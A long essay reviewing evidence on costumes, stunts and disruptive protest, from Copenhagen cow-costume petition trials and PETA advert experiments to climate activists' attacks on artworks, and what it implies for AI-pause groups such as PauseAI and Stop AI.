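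Props that single out an executive need similar care. Fortune (2026) suggested after the April attack that Altman might be suffering for being the industry's most visible figure. Protesters make giant heads of people because they are visible, too. A caricature of Musk walking to Downing Street is plainly satire, but a crowd attacking an effigy of Altman outside his office would be harder to dismiss as a joke. When New York protesters held a show trial of Altman in July 2026, their executioner destroyed a cardboard phone rather than an effigy, which was probably wiser.

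PauseAI's basic claim is alarming even when its signs are checked. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, pointed to a documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". The sign has no blood or threats on it. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can still radicalise young and anxious people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping organisations that want regulation with violent ones, and thought that ignoring their concerns could feed extremism. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that non-violent organising gave people "something other than violence to do".

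All three could be right about different people. A frightening message might push one person towards violence, while a local group gives another a safer outlet. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell which is more common. But if Weiss-Blatt's objection is to the claim of extinction itself, PauseAI cannot satisfy her by changing its costumes or lettering, and would have to stop saying what it believes.

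### Dressing up or dressing soberly

Activists disagree about how to deal with these risks. PauseAI US describes its message as "strong and serious" and wants to deliver it as a moral appeal. The argument for sober dress is that people are more likely to believe a frightening claim from someone who looks sensible. In a famous precedent from the American civil rights movement, many of the Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 wore jackets and ties. James Kilpatrick, a segregationist newspaper editor in Virginia, admitted in print that they compared well with the "ragtail rabble" of white youths who came to heckle them.

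Others think an enjoyable protest is more likely to attract people and keep them coming. Mehta made the argument lightly before the July march in San Francisco, telling readers that their coolest friends would be there. Sloan went and found it better than expected. Passing a baseball stadium during a game, Sloan thought that most of the fans inside probably agreed with the marchers more than with the AI companies. If so, ordinary people need an appealing invitation more than they need persuading about the danger, and a brass band is a decent way to invite them. At the fourth event of its kind in New York, 404 Media found a hundred or so people dancing through the city in pointed hats despite very hot weather.

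Srdja Popovic, who helped lead the Serbian movement against Slobodan Milošević, calls the political use of humour "laughtivism". His group once painted Milošević's face on a barrel and left it in a Belgrade shopping street with a stick, so that passers-by could hit it. The police were photographed taking the barrel away. The stunt cost little and made a feared government look foolish. PauseAI US would surely not allow a protest that invited strangers to hit a picture of a politician.

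Some marchers care more about what they have to chant than about what anyone is wearing. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a participant in the joint march in London in February 2026 approved of the chant "Pause AI" and liked it even better with "'Cause we don't wanna die" added. They stayed silent for "Pull the plug", partly because it promoted another group, and for "Stop the slop", because they hadn't come to protest against poor-quality AI content. They thought they might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked.

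Kilpatrick's students in their ties and the Portland protester in a frog costume both relied on an opponent who behaved worse than they did. AI protesters seldom have such an opponent. The people walking past them into OpenAI are mostly quiet office workers, so neither a tie nor a frog costume creates much contrast. The better choice depends on which accusation a group most needs to answer. Stop AI has had to explain a lockdown, so a frog costume could help it look harmless. The costume would not help PauseAI, which has more reason to worry about looking crazy.

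## Field tests of costumes and creative tactics

An activist can test a costume by wearing it for half an hour while doing a job, then continuing the same job without it. Volunteers did this on a bridge in Copenhagen for *The Nordic Experiment* (Duncombe and Harrebye, 2018). Stephen Duncombe, of New York University, and Silas Harrebye, of Roskilde University, had planned a matching trial in Oslo but couldn't put together a team there, so the study became known as the Copenhagen Experiment.

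The team campaigned for a proposed Danish tax on meat on the afternoons of 15, 16 and 17 May 2018. They worked on Dronning Louises Bro, a bridge where people cycle home from work and sit in the sun. Each day they used an ordinary tactic and a creative version of it. They chose the tax because it was in the news and they thought few Danes had fixed opinions about it.

### A rap and a minefield of dung

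On the first day, Pelle Møller, a freestyle rapper, gave a political speech five times and performed a rap five times. He had written both from the same facts. In the speech he told the crowd how much beef Danes eat and how that affects the climate. In the rap he admitted that he loved beef and apologised to a cow.

Five observers counted the people who stopped for ten seconds or more. All five counted more for the rap than for the speech. The smallest increase was from 13 people to 14, and the largest was from 6 to 19. The observers applied their instructions so differently that Duncombe and Harrebye advise against comparing one observer's counts with another's. Slightly more people joined in during the speech, but mostly to object, including one man who said he was going to eat more meat.

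The comparison was slightly unfair to the speech, because Møller was a professional rapper and delivered the speech in the manner of "a tired politician and a shrill activist". The banner behind him called for a green tax on meat during the speech, but during the rap it read "This Shit Is An Issue!" and told people to think about that when they ate. Neither the speech nor the lyrics mentioned a tax, so the rap's audience, though bigger, had less chance of learning the demand.

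On the third day, the team took 27 minutes to hand out 160 plain leaflets that led with facts while wearing ordinary clothes. They then put on cow costumes, played loud fart sounds over a sound system, and laid piles of real cow dung across the walkway, each with its own small protest sign. This time they handed out 160 leaflets with a picture of dung on them in 19 minutes. A woman walking with her daughter told an interviewer that she took one because of the dung and otherwise "wouldn't have cared".

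People in cow costumes handed out 8.4 leaflets a minute, 42 per cent more than the 5.9 handed out by people in ordinary clothes. The costumes may have contributed nothing to this difference if 42 per cent more people crossed the bridge in the second session, when the costumes were worn. The team had set up a camera to count them, but it failed. The second session was later in the afternoon, when more people may have been leaving work. Police also arrived partway through it. In a diary of the trial, *The Nordic Experiment* (2018), the Center for Artistic Activism joked that a police presence increases the consumption of leaflets.

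The central joke was also scientifically wrong. Cattle release most of their methane by belching, and the gas warms the planet. Møller told his audience that it eats through the ozone layer.

### Eleven more signatures per hundred approaches

The petition on the second day produced the trial's best-known result and most useful data. Four petitioners dressed as cows spent 35 minutes asking strangers to sign, with the fart machine running, and then spent another 35 minutes asking in ordinary clothes. They recorded both signatures and refusals.

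| Petitioner | Signatures in cow costume | Signatures in ordinary clothes | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 35 approaches (28.6%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 11.1 |
| 2 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 14 of 90 (15.6%) | 6.9 |
| 3 | 7 of 52 (13.5%) | 10 of 76 (13.2%) | 0.3 |
| 4 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | 57.1 |
| All four | 41 of 145 (28.3%) | 42 of 248 (16.9%) | 11.3 |

The cows therefore got about 11 more signatures for every 100 people they approached. If each approach is treated as a separate trial, like the toss of a coin, the uncertainty is easy to work out:

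standard error = √(0.283 × 0.717 ÷ 145 + 0.169 × 0.831 ÷ 248) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

95% confidence interval = 11.3 ± 1.96 × 4.4 ≈ 3 to 20 points

By this calculation, the costume probably helped, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. However, the 393 approaches were not independent trials, because the same four people made all of them on one bridge on one sunny afternoon, and a petitioner's charm, mood and habits affect every approach they make.

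The result depends heavily on the fourth petitioner, who approached only 18 people in 35 minutes while wearing a cow costume and persuaded 15 of them. The costume may have been very appealing, or people may have walked up already wanting to sign. The petitioner may also have picked out people who were already smiling, or forgotten to note some refusals. Without the fourth petitioner, the success rates are 20.5 per cent and 15 per cent. The gap shrinks to about 5 points, with an interval from −3 to 14, which includes zero.

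Another way to allow for the problem is to treat each petitioner as one observation. All four did better as cows, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to do better with or without the cow costume. The average difference is 19 points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −22 to 60. Another thousand passers-by would hardly narrow that interval, so the experiment needed more petitioners, days and bridges.

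More surprisingly, the costume did not produce more signatures. The cows collected 41 and the people in ordinary clothes collected 42 in the same time, because the cows approached far fewer people. Their conversations may have been longer, or the outfit may have slowed them down. The costume was no help on a crowded bridge, where there was always somebody else to ask. It would be more useful outside an office with few passers-by, which is closer to the situation of two dozen people outside OpenAI.

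Duncombe and Harrebye wrote in 2018 that the creative approach did better on every quantitative measure. The summary published by Commons Library, an online collection of material for activists, says "nearly every". That wording is safer because both approaches collected the same number of signatures, and two of the five observers on the first day saw less interest in the rap than in the speech.

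The petition result also can't be attributed to the costumes alone, because the banner and the sound changed with them. The petitioners always wore the cow costumes first, so by the time they changed into ordinary clothes, they had already been refused a hundred times, and some of the people on the benches had signed or made up their minds. A better design would have alternated between costumes and ordinary clothes every ten minutes and tested the costume without the fart sounds.

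Both researchers are also creative activists. Duncombe co-founded the Center for Artistic Activism, which trains people in these methods, and Harrebye had attended one of its workshops. The volunteers knew what the experiment was about, so any who hoped for a good result might have smiled more when wearing a cow mask or counted a glance as "interest". The researchers did publish the counts for each petitioner, including the odd ones.

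### What people remembered

The full study drew on 108 interviews, 30 observation sheets and 25 replies to a survey sent two weeks later. The interviews explain why the creative versions so easily did better than ordinary canvassing. People called the ordinary versions annoying, predictable and tiresome, and one compared the campaigners to the Moonies and Scientologists who had pestered them since their youth. They called the creative versions funny, surprising and captivating. The costume may have a smaller advantage over a march, because people don't have to avoid marchers the way Danes try to avoid canvassers.

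In their journal article *The Copenhagen Experiment* (2022), Duncombe and Harrebye report that people remembered the creative versions better and did more about the issue afterwards. This is encouraging, but there were only 25 replies across three days and two versions of each tactic, or about four per version. The respondents were also an unusual group, because interviewers had stopped them for looking interested, and they had then agreed to give their contact details and replied.

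The article also reports that the novelty and humour that made people stop could leave them confused, sceptical about the issue, or less inclined to take the activists seriously. One person on the bridge preferred the speech because they found the rap a bit like a circus. This fits the laboratory finding that people discount a message they take as a joke.

### A man dressed as a cigarette packet

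João Arbués Moreira repeated the experiment in Portugal for a master's degree. *The Birth of Gen Free* (Moreira, 2022) replaced the meat tax with a proposal to ban the sale of tobacco to anyone born after 2008, and the public speech with a small demonstration, because demonstrations are more common than public speeches in Portugal.

This time the camera worked during the leafleting. In the plain version, 122 of 483 passers-by took a pamphlet, or 25 per cent. In the creative version, people had to zigzag through a grid of poles made to look like cigarettes, and 188 of 568 took one, or 33 per cent. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 13 if each passer-by is treated as a separate trial. The number of passers-by rose by 18 per cent between the two sessions because people were leaving work, a kind of change the Copenhagen team could not rule out. Moreira's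 creative version still did better after correcting for this rise, but costumes cannot explain the difference because the volunteers did not wear any.

The petition test provides weaker evidence. Volunteers collected 13 signatures in the plain version and 22 when they stood behind giant cardboard cigarettes and a curtain of harmless smoke. Moreira couldn't film the narrow street safely, so nobody knows how many people passed. If the two versions were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

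Only the demonstration used a costume. A volunteer dressed as a cigarette packet pointed a prop pistol at the public from behind a sign that read "The tobacco industry is killing Portugal". The costumed version had 587 passers-by and the plain version had 581. Observers recorded 198 instances of people paying attention to the costumed version and 74 for the plain one. They also recorded 42 interactions with the costumed version and 4 with the plain one. Nobody photographed or filmed the plain version, but observers saw people photograph or film the costumed one 17 times. Later that day, a friend of a friend sent a picture of the cigarette packet to a WhatsApp group that included one of the observers.

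Those 17 photographs may be the most relevant result in either study for planning a visual stunt, because a costume led strangers to take and share pictures without an editor. However, the prop pistol may have prompted some of the photographs, and PauseAI US would presumably not allow one, since it turns away signs with blood on them.

The creative version was worse at explaining what Moreira wanted. Eight of the 42 people interviewed after taking a pamphlet from the cigarette maze said they smoked and wanted to stop, but the proposed law was meant for people too young to have started. Others said they would do nothing because neither they nor their friends smoked. One at first thought the campaign was about cigarette ends on the pavement, and understood it only after talking to the activists and reading the pamphlet at home.

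A week later, 27 of the 49 people Moreira contacted answered a short questionnaire. Of those who had seen a creative version, 87.5 per cent remembered something like the giant cigarettes or the smoke. Only 48 per cent of all respondents could say that the campaign was for a law like the one he proposed. Some 59 per cent said they had talked to friends or family about it. Moreira concludes that creative activism is more memorable, but gives no comparable figures for people who saw the plain versions. His figures do show that people can remember a prop but forget the demand or never notice it.

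Both trials counted signatures, which could reflect support for the activists or for the law. A person who signs for an activist in a cow costume may agree with the tax or may just like the costume. The ambiguity remains when activists wear plain clothes, since one of Moreira's interviewees said they signed partly because the volunteers were nice. To separate the two kinds of support, the interviewers would have had to ask everyone who passed, including those who refused to sign, what they thought of the activists and of the law.

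### Floods and protesters on Facebook

Extinction Rebellion has helped to test which pictures persuade people to take a first step towards joining it. In the weeks before local talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, over 350,000 Facebook users received adverts inviting them to register an interest. Ganga Shreedhar, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, ran the trial with Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) gives the design. Each user was randomly assigned one of six adverts, which combined one of two messages with one of three kinds of picture:

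| | Flooding | A protest | A diverse group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation ("don't stand by idly") | Best overall | Weaker than flooding | Weaker than flooding |
| Polite request | Weaker than the exhortation | Weaker than the exhortation | Weaker than the exhortation |

People in earlier focus groups had said they would prefer the polite request, so asking people which stunt they would like may not show activists which one will work. The click rates were also low. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, reports that the most successful combination varied by city and got clicks from 2 per cent of users in the best city and around 1.5 per cent in the other two. Even if all 350,000 users had seen an advert that did this well, they would have produced only 5,000 to 7,000 clicks.

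Clicks are also a weak measure of attendance at the talk. Some people click out of curiosity or to confirm that they dislike Extinction Rebellion, and the researchers could not tell who turned up.

The trial did not include costumes. Its protest pictures were the kind that Extinction Rebellion normally uses, and they did worse than pictures of the harm. A climate group can act on this by putting a flooded street in its adverts, but PauseAI has no equivalent photograph. The trial doesn't show whether a picture of people in costume would do better or worse than a picture of people with placards.

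Local knowledge seemed to matter as well. The response was weakest in Cardiff and strongest in Birmingham, although Cardiff has a higher risk of flooding. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) suggests that a flood picture works only if people know about the risk and connect it with climate change. A group that advertised with a picture of hacked servers would face the same problem.

Shreedhar argues that politeness failed because tone has to match the situation. A gentle invitation next to a picture of a flood may make the emergency seem less real. If she is right, a brass band could have the same effect on a warning about extinction. That is a guess, though, because the experiment tested wording, and people may react quite differently to dancing in the street than to a polite sentence on a screen.

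### Climate art in Paris

At ArtCOP21, a festival held alongside the 2015 United Nations climate summit in Paris, the Norwegian psychologists Sommer and Klöckner studied whether art about a danger should frighten people or give them hope. For *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?*, they asked visitors what they felt and thought after looking at one of 37 works. According to Artnet News' *Can Art Change Minds About Climate Change?*, 874 people answered.

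The researchers sorted the works into four groups by the reactions they produced. One group, which they called the "comforting utopia", contained playful, colourful visions of a better future. *Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts*, a review of research in the field, reports that these works made visitors hopeful and happy but prompted very little reflection, and that visitors found them simplistic or of low artistic quality. The works that did best drew attention to the problem and offered hope of a solution, according to Pacific Standard's *How Art Can Inspire Viewers Toward Climate Action*.

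Few AI props manage both. The chain on OpenAI's doors probably came closest, although an arrest is not everyone's idea of hope.

In a second paper on the festival, *Visual art inspired by climate change*, Klöckner and Sommer (2021) used 883 questionnaires to test whether viewers first feel something, pleasant or unpleasant, then judge the work's quality, then reflect on it, and whether this reflection is associated with support for climate policies. The data fitted this account, but visitors answered all the questions at one sitting, so the data cannot establish which reaction came first. People who already supported climate policies may also have been more ready to reflect.

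The survey can't establish Artnet News's claim that hopeful art changed people's feelings about the climate crisis, because nobody asked the visitors how they felt beforehand or questioned a similar group who had not seen the art. Most visitors probably came to the climate festival because they cared about the climate.

### Meeting the costume in a newspaper

Very few people who hear about an AI protest see it in person. In Copenhagen and Portugal, the costume had to make a busy person stop, and then a volunteer or a leaflet explained the message. Moreira's interviewee who misunderstood the message had both to correct the mistake. Someone who sees a costume in a news photograph may get only a caption and a headline, and can't ask the person in the cow costume to explain. The costume's main advantage, making people stop, also no longer helps, because the reader is already looking at the news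 and isn't trying to avoid anyone.

The field tests are more informative about how a picture gets into the news. Moreira's cigarette packet attracted cameras, unlike the plain version. On the night of the dung test, Copenhagen's biggest tabloid led with a story about the "demonstration". This is only one story, and the police van may have helped, but it is consistent with the much larger Belgian study, in which theatre improved a protest's chances of getting on television. None of this shows whether the tabloid's readers became more supportive of taxing meat.

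The Facebook trial comes closer to a reader's experience because it showed pictures to people who were looking at something else. But Extinction Rebellion wrote the accompanying text, which a newspaper would not have allowed. In an experiment described in University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), reading a news report about a disruptive climate action raised awareness of climate change but also risked a backlash. That experiment was about disruption, so it doesn't show how costumes affect readers.

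Researchers could test the effect of costumes directly with a simple experiment. They could show people the same article about an AI protest with a photograph of marchers either wearing giant heads or not, and then ask separately about the marchers and about a pause in AI development. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for a pause from 50 to 55 per cent, they would need nearly 1,600 readers for each photograph, whom a survey company could recruit online in a few days.

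## Animal-rights stunts and the cost of shock

Nobody has run that experiment with giant heads, but psychologists have run a similar one using pictures of naked women from People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). PETA is an American animal-rights group that has staged stunts since 1980 and is unusually frank about why.

### Why PETA takes its clothes off

PETA's *Animal Rights Uncompromised* says that news media rarely find the facts about animal suffering interesting enough to cover, so the group will spread its message even if that means "wearing a funny costume, engaging in a public stunt, or taking our clothes off". Its opponents are mostly wealthy industries that can buy advertising, while PETA relies on press coverage as free "advertising". At a public discussion about the group's use of nudity, a PETA representative said it had wonderful stories about building houses for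 dogs kept in back yards. PETA says news outlets wanted controversy, nudity and celebrities instead.

Ingrid Newkirk, the group's founder, told the British magazine Prospect that the press wants something "sexy or oppressive, confrontational, interesting, amusing". She has posed naked on a meat hook between pig carcasses. She has also stood outside Fortnum & Mason, a London food shop, with a bloody feeding tube in her mouth to protest against foie gras, which farmers make by force-feeding ducks and geese.

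These stunts have good action logic because a human body takes the place of the animal's, as it does when activists sit in cages. The slogan of Newkirk's favourite campaign, "I'd rather go naked than wear fur", explains the nudity. The nudity is less closely connected to the message in "Vegans Are Red Hot", an advert in which a model posed naked to promote vegan food.

It is harder to tell whether the stunts work. In 2006 Newkirk and other campaigners smeared red paint over themselves and the window of Jean-Paul Gaultier's shop in Paris. The designer gave up fur 12 years later, but by then several other fashion houses had already done so. PETA also points to its 10.4 million members and supporters, but some of them may have joined because of its undercover investigations and court cases.

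Prospect asked Newkirk whether an annoying stunt could put people off. She replied that nobody would buy an extra steak because PETA had asked them to go vegan "while dressed as carrots". She is probably right about that, but a stunt can do harm in other ways. It might make people less willing to sign a petition, for example.

### Testing the naked adverts

Bongiorno, Bain and Haslam (2013), in *When Sex Doesn't Sell*, measured that willingness in two experiments. In the first, 82 male students in Australia each saw three PETA adverts. A computer randomly assigned each student either adverts showing women naked or in lingerie, or adverts from the same campaigns showing clothed women. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to do things like sign a PETA petition.

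The second experiment used six adverts of each kind and 280 American men and women, who also suggested ways to raise concern for animals. The researchers left vegetarians and vegans out of both experiments because PETA had already persuaded them.

| | Saw clothed women | Saw sexualised women | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to support PETA, Australian men (1–7) | 3.28 | 2.65 | 0.47 |
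| Willingness to support PETA, Americans (1–7) | 3.18 | 2.73 | 0.32 |
| Helpful ideas per person, Americans | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The effects are small to moderate, and the Australian estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 0.9. The Australian men found the sexualised adverts more arousing, but their arousal was unrelated to their support for PETA.

Bongiorno and colleagues think the adverts reduced support because viewers saw the women as less human. Participants rated the women on qualities often seen as uniquely human, such as being "civilized" or "refined". The Australians gave the sexualised women 4.8 out of 10 and the clothed women 6.1. Participants who gave lower scores were also less willing to support PETA.

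The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in support. The researchers could randomly assign the adverts but not people's opinions of the women, so somebody annoyed by an advert might have rated both the woman and PETA poorly. The Americans also found the sexualised women less credible as campaigners. Their ratings of credibility and humanness were closely related (correlation 0.64), which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two, although the statistical analysis favoured humanness.

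The Americans also wrote suggestions in response to a question about animals. Both groups averaged just under two comments each, but people who had seen the sexualised adverts criticised PETA twice as often. The nudity had shifted attention from animals to PETA. One person wrote that it "might as well just sponsor porn".

Bongiorno and colleagues say that the sexualised adverts can backfire. That may be too strong, because neither experiment included people who saw no advert. The naked adverts may have reduced support for PETA, or just increased it less than the clothed ones did. The difference matters because PETA uses nudity to reach more people. A naked advert that wins less support per viewer than a clothed one could still win more in total if it reaches three times as many people. But if naked adverts reduce support, reaching more people loses PETA more of it.

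### The activist's dilemma

The activist's dilemma is the finding that the actions that attract the most attention can also lose the most public support. Matthew Feinberg, a social psychologist, began studying it after protesters blocked his path at the University of California, Berkeley. He agreed with their cause but struggled to sympathise with them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

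Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma*, which drew on an early draft, some participants in the animal-rights case read about activists who broke into a testing laboratory and released the animals, while others read about activists who marched peacefully outside. Other experiments involved protesters who blocked an abortion clinic or held up traffic to a Donald Trump rally.

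The extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. In three of the experiments, the researchers found that people who read about an extreme protest judged it immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the movement, then identified with it less, and then supported it less. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way. In the draft, participants who read about the traffic jam near the rally became more supportive of Trump, while those who read about a moderate protest did not change their minds.

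*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) gives the clearest figures on how much extreme tactics reduce support for an animal-rights group. About 1,100 people read about an invented group. In one version, it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In another, it blocked traffic, drenched streets and meat lorries in the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Average support was 3.94 for the peaceful group and 2.99 for the other, a gap of about half a standard deviation. It is impossible to say how much of the gap was due to the blood, because the same readers also learned that the group sometimes advocated violence.

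The researchers also varied what the group wanted. Support was 4.46 when the group wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, but only 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals for food altogether. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the tactics. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban could therefore reduce its support more than its use of chains does, although people may find a ban on smarter-than-human AI easier to accept than a ban on meat.

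Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists generally thought it would increase popular support. PauseAI's advice that peaceful protest does not backfire is compatible with the experiments, because the peaceful protests did better.

### Replies and replications

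James Ozden, who has studied protest at Social Change Lab, objected to *Feinberg et al., 2020* on much the same grounds that PETA could object to the advert experiments. He points out that the study showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life extreme protests reach far more people than moderate ones. A smaller benefit per viewer could then add up to a larger benefit overall, but only if the average viewer becomes more supportive. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who read about a protest with people who don't.

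Two later experiments did so. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* describes a preregistered French experiment on reactions to protests of increasing severity. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from a British trial that used 100 real news articles. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on a third experiment, in which Jarren Nylund and colleagues compared a blockade and spray paint with a peaceful rally.

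| Experiment | Participants | Reaction to the protesters | Reaction to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| French experiment | 8,001 | Less support for the group | Less support for climate policies |
| British news articles | 3,222 | Fewer people called themselves environmentalists (down 5 points from 54%) | More support for environmental policies (up 3 points from 47%) |
| Nylund's second study | 511, in Britain | Less support for the group | More concern about climate change, and no loss of support found |

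In all the experiments, disruption made people want to keep their distance from the protesters. The results differ on how it affects support for the cause. The French result weakens Ozden's argument most, because a bigger audience would have meant a bigger loss of support.

Findings may differ because people are more familiar with some protesters than others. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, note that researchers who find harm have mostly used invented groups in laboratory experiments, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or even a benefit. They suggest people may be annoyed at first and then get used to the protests. Nylund also thinks support for climate action may be resilient because the issue is so widely recognised. AI groups lack both advantages, since most people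 who read about Stop AI will be meeting it for the first time, much like the participants in a laboratory experiment, and few will have a settled opinion about pausing AI.

An unpopular group might still help a more moderate one by making it look reasonable. In the animal-rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, support for a peaceful group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 when people first read about a group with radical tactics. The increase was only about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the much larger French experiment found no such benefit. PauseAI would be unwise to count on Stop AI's blockades to improve its own reputation.

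### Running onto a racecourse

Animal Rising, a British group that campaigns for a plant-based food system, disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, on 15 April 2023. Its activists got onto the track and delayed the start. Social Change Lab's Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that more than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day. Its spokespeople received over 60 interview invitations, and donations and sign-ups rose sharply.

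The researchers surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. The more people had heard about the protest, the more they had thought about animal welfare, but the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals. People who already had unfavourable views accounted for this lower agreement, while the few with very favourable views agreed more.

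Nobody had randomly assigned people to hear about the protest, so something else in the news could have affected their views. Three horses died over the Grand National weekend, as The Conversation notes, and the trainer of Hill Sixteen, one of the three, blamed the protest for agitating his horse. Some viewers may have thought that the activists had endangered the animals they wanted to protect. People who heard about the protest on ITV, which broadcast the race, were also less supportive of Animal Rising than those who heard about it on the BBC.

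Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports a survey of 1,356 people six months later. The link between hearing about Animal Rising's protest and having worse attitudes to animals had largely disappeared, but people had also gone back to thinking about animal welfare only as often as they did before the race.

Attitudes to animals improved over those six months whether or not people knew about this protest, so it is hard to credit the protest with the change. Social Change Lab's director suggested in The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* that disruptive protests may help make such a shift possible. The new donors and recruits are a more convincing benefit, and a small group could find them more useful than a few days of national attention.

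### Wallace on the king's portrait

In a gentler stunt on 11 June 2024, two Animal Rising activists in a London gallery stuck a poster of Wallace, the cheese-loving inventor from the *Wallace and Gromit* films, over the face of King Charles III in a new portrait. A speech bubble read "No cheese, Gromit. Look at all this cruelty on RSPCA farms!" Staff removed the posters within about 15 seconds, and a plastic cover protected the painting.

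Two days earlier the group had published an investigation of 45 farms approved by the RSPCA, Britain's best-known animal charity. Elston (2024) reported in *King turned into Wallace and Gromit character in animal rights protest* that the investigation alleged 280 breaches of the law. The king was the charity's patron and, according to his wife, loved Wallace and Gromit. One of the activists said they wanted to get his attention in a way he would enjoy. A cartoon on a royal portrait has little obvious connection to farms, but the speech bubble stated the accusation and appeared in any photograph of the poster.

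The accusation also reached the news reports. Euronews (2024) mentioned the farms before it described what had happened to the painting. ABC News' *A portrait of King Charles III was defaced* was less favorable and used the word "vandalism" in its opening sentence, but it quoted the speech bubble and explained the investigation. It also mentioned a recent attack by climate protesters on the case holding a copy of the Magna Carta. After several such attacks on paintings and other treasures, even a joke that damaged nothing could look like another attack. The RSPCA also called the stunt vandalism and said that Animal Rising was distracting it from helping animals.

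The dispute about the farms continued long after the stunt. An independent review of 200 farms found the approval scheme to be "operating effectively", according to RSPCA Assured, which runs it. ITV News' *Chris Packham and Caroline Lucas quit RSPCA roles after animal cruelty claims* (2024) reports that Animal Rising released slaughterhouse footage that December, and that the RSPCA suspended three of the slaughterhouses from the scheme. Packham, a television presenter, resigned as the charity's president, and Lucas, a former Green MP, resigned as a vice-president. The footage explains their resignations much better than the poster does. The poster made more people aware of the investigation in its first week, but there seems to be no survey of what they thought of it.

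### What a harmless costume lacks

A robot suit does not degrade anyone in the way that PETA's adverts did, except perhaps the wearer, who chose to put it on. Giant heads might, because they mock the person they depict. Viewers may mind less when that person is a billionaire, but Bongiorno and colleagues tested only pictures of women.

A costume is also neither dangerous nor disruptive, so it gives people little reason to judge the wearer immoral. In Feinberg's experiments, the loss of support began with that judgment. Someone in a robot suit who blocks OpenAI's door does give people a reason to make it. The protests the French researchers studied included the occupation of an office building, and a blockade is much closer to that than to a parade.

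Costumes often do share one problem with the more harmful stunts, which is weak action logic. Commons Library's *Making a Scene and Making Sense* reports that Social Change Lab examined protests by Animal Rising and the climate group Just Stop Oil, and found that disruptive protests with low action logic got the most media coverage and, partly as a result, more donations. In two British experiments, however, protests of this kind reduced support for the group. Those protests were disruptive as well as puzzling, so people might forgive a puzzling costume that doesn't disrupt anything.

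People can also distance themselves from protesters they don't consider immoral. Few would condemn Newkirk's carrots, but many would be embarrassed to be seen with them. None of these experiments compared a silly, harmless protest with a plain one. The British trial with real news articles is some evidence that embarrassment need not hurt the cause, since its readers became less likely to call themselves environmentalists but more likely to support environmental policies.

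## Climate attacks on artworks and public opinion

Researchers know more about the public's reaction to climate activists' attacks on famous artworks than about its reaction to almost any other visual stunt. The attacks were cheap and easy to photograph, like a robot costume, but they looked destructive and most people hated them. This makes them a good test of whether a cause suffers when the public dislikes its activists.

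### Soup on *Sunflowers*

On 13 October 2022, Phoebe Plummer and Anna Holland went to the National Gallery in London to prepare an attack on Vincent van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. They returned the next day with glue and a tin of tomato soup each. They took off their outer clothes to show their Just Stop Oil T-shirts, threw the soup at the painting and glued themselves to the wall. They had spoken to a journalist and arranged for someone to film them, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025).

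A sheet of glass protected the painting, which was back on display about six hours later. Repairs to the antique frame were estimated to cost £8,000 to £10,000. In September 2024 a judge sentenced Plummer to 24 months in prison and Holland to 20. He gave more weight to what might have happened if the soup had got past the glass than to the damage to the frame. The Court of Appeal found that he was wrong to treat the pair's conscientious motives and their rights to free expression and assembly as irrelevant, but it upheld both sentences. In October 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to its summary of *R v Hallam and others (Appellants)* (2025).

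In May 2022, before the soup attack on *Sunflowers*, a protester at the Louvre in Paris hit the *Mona Lisa* with a pie. He had come in a wheelchair, disguised as an elderly woman, but the costume had nothing to do with his message. Nine days after the soup attack, activists from the group Last Generation threw mashed potatoes at a Monet in Potsdam, Germany. Others glued themselves to the glass over Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* or poured black liquid over a Klimt. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) counted 60 such protests worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024, with more in Italy than in any other country.

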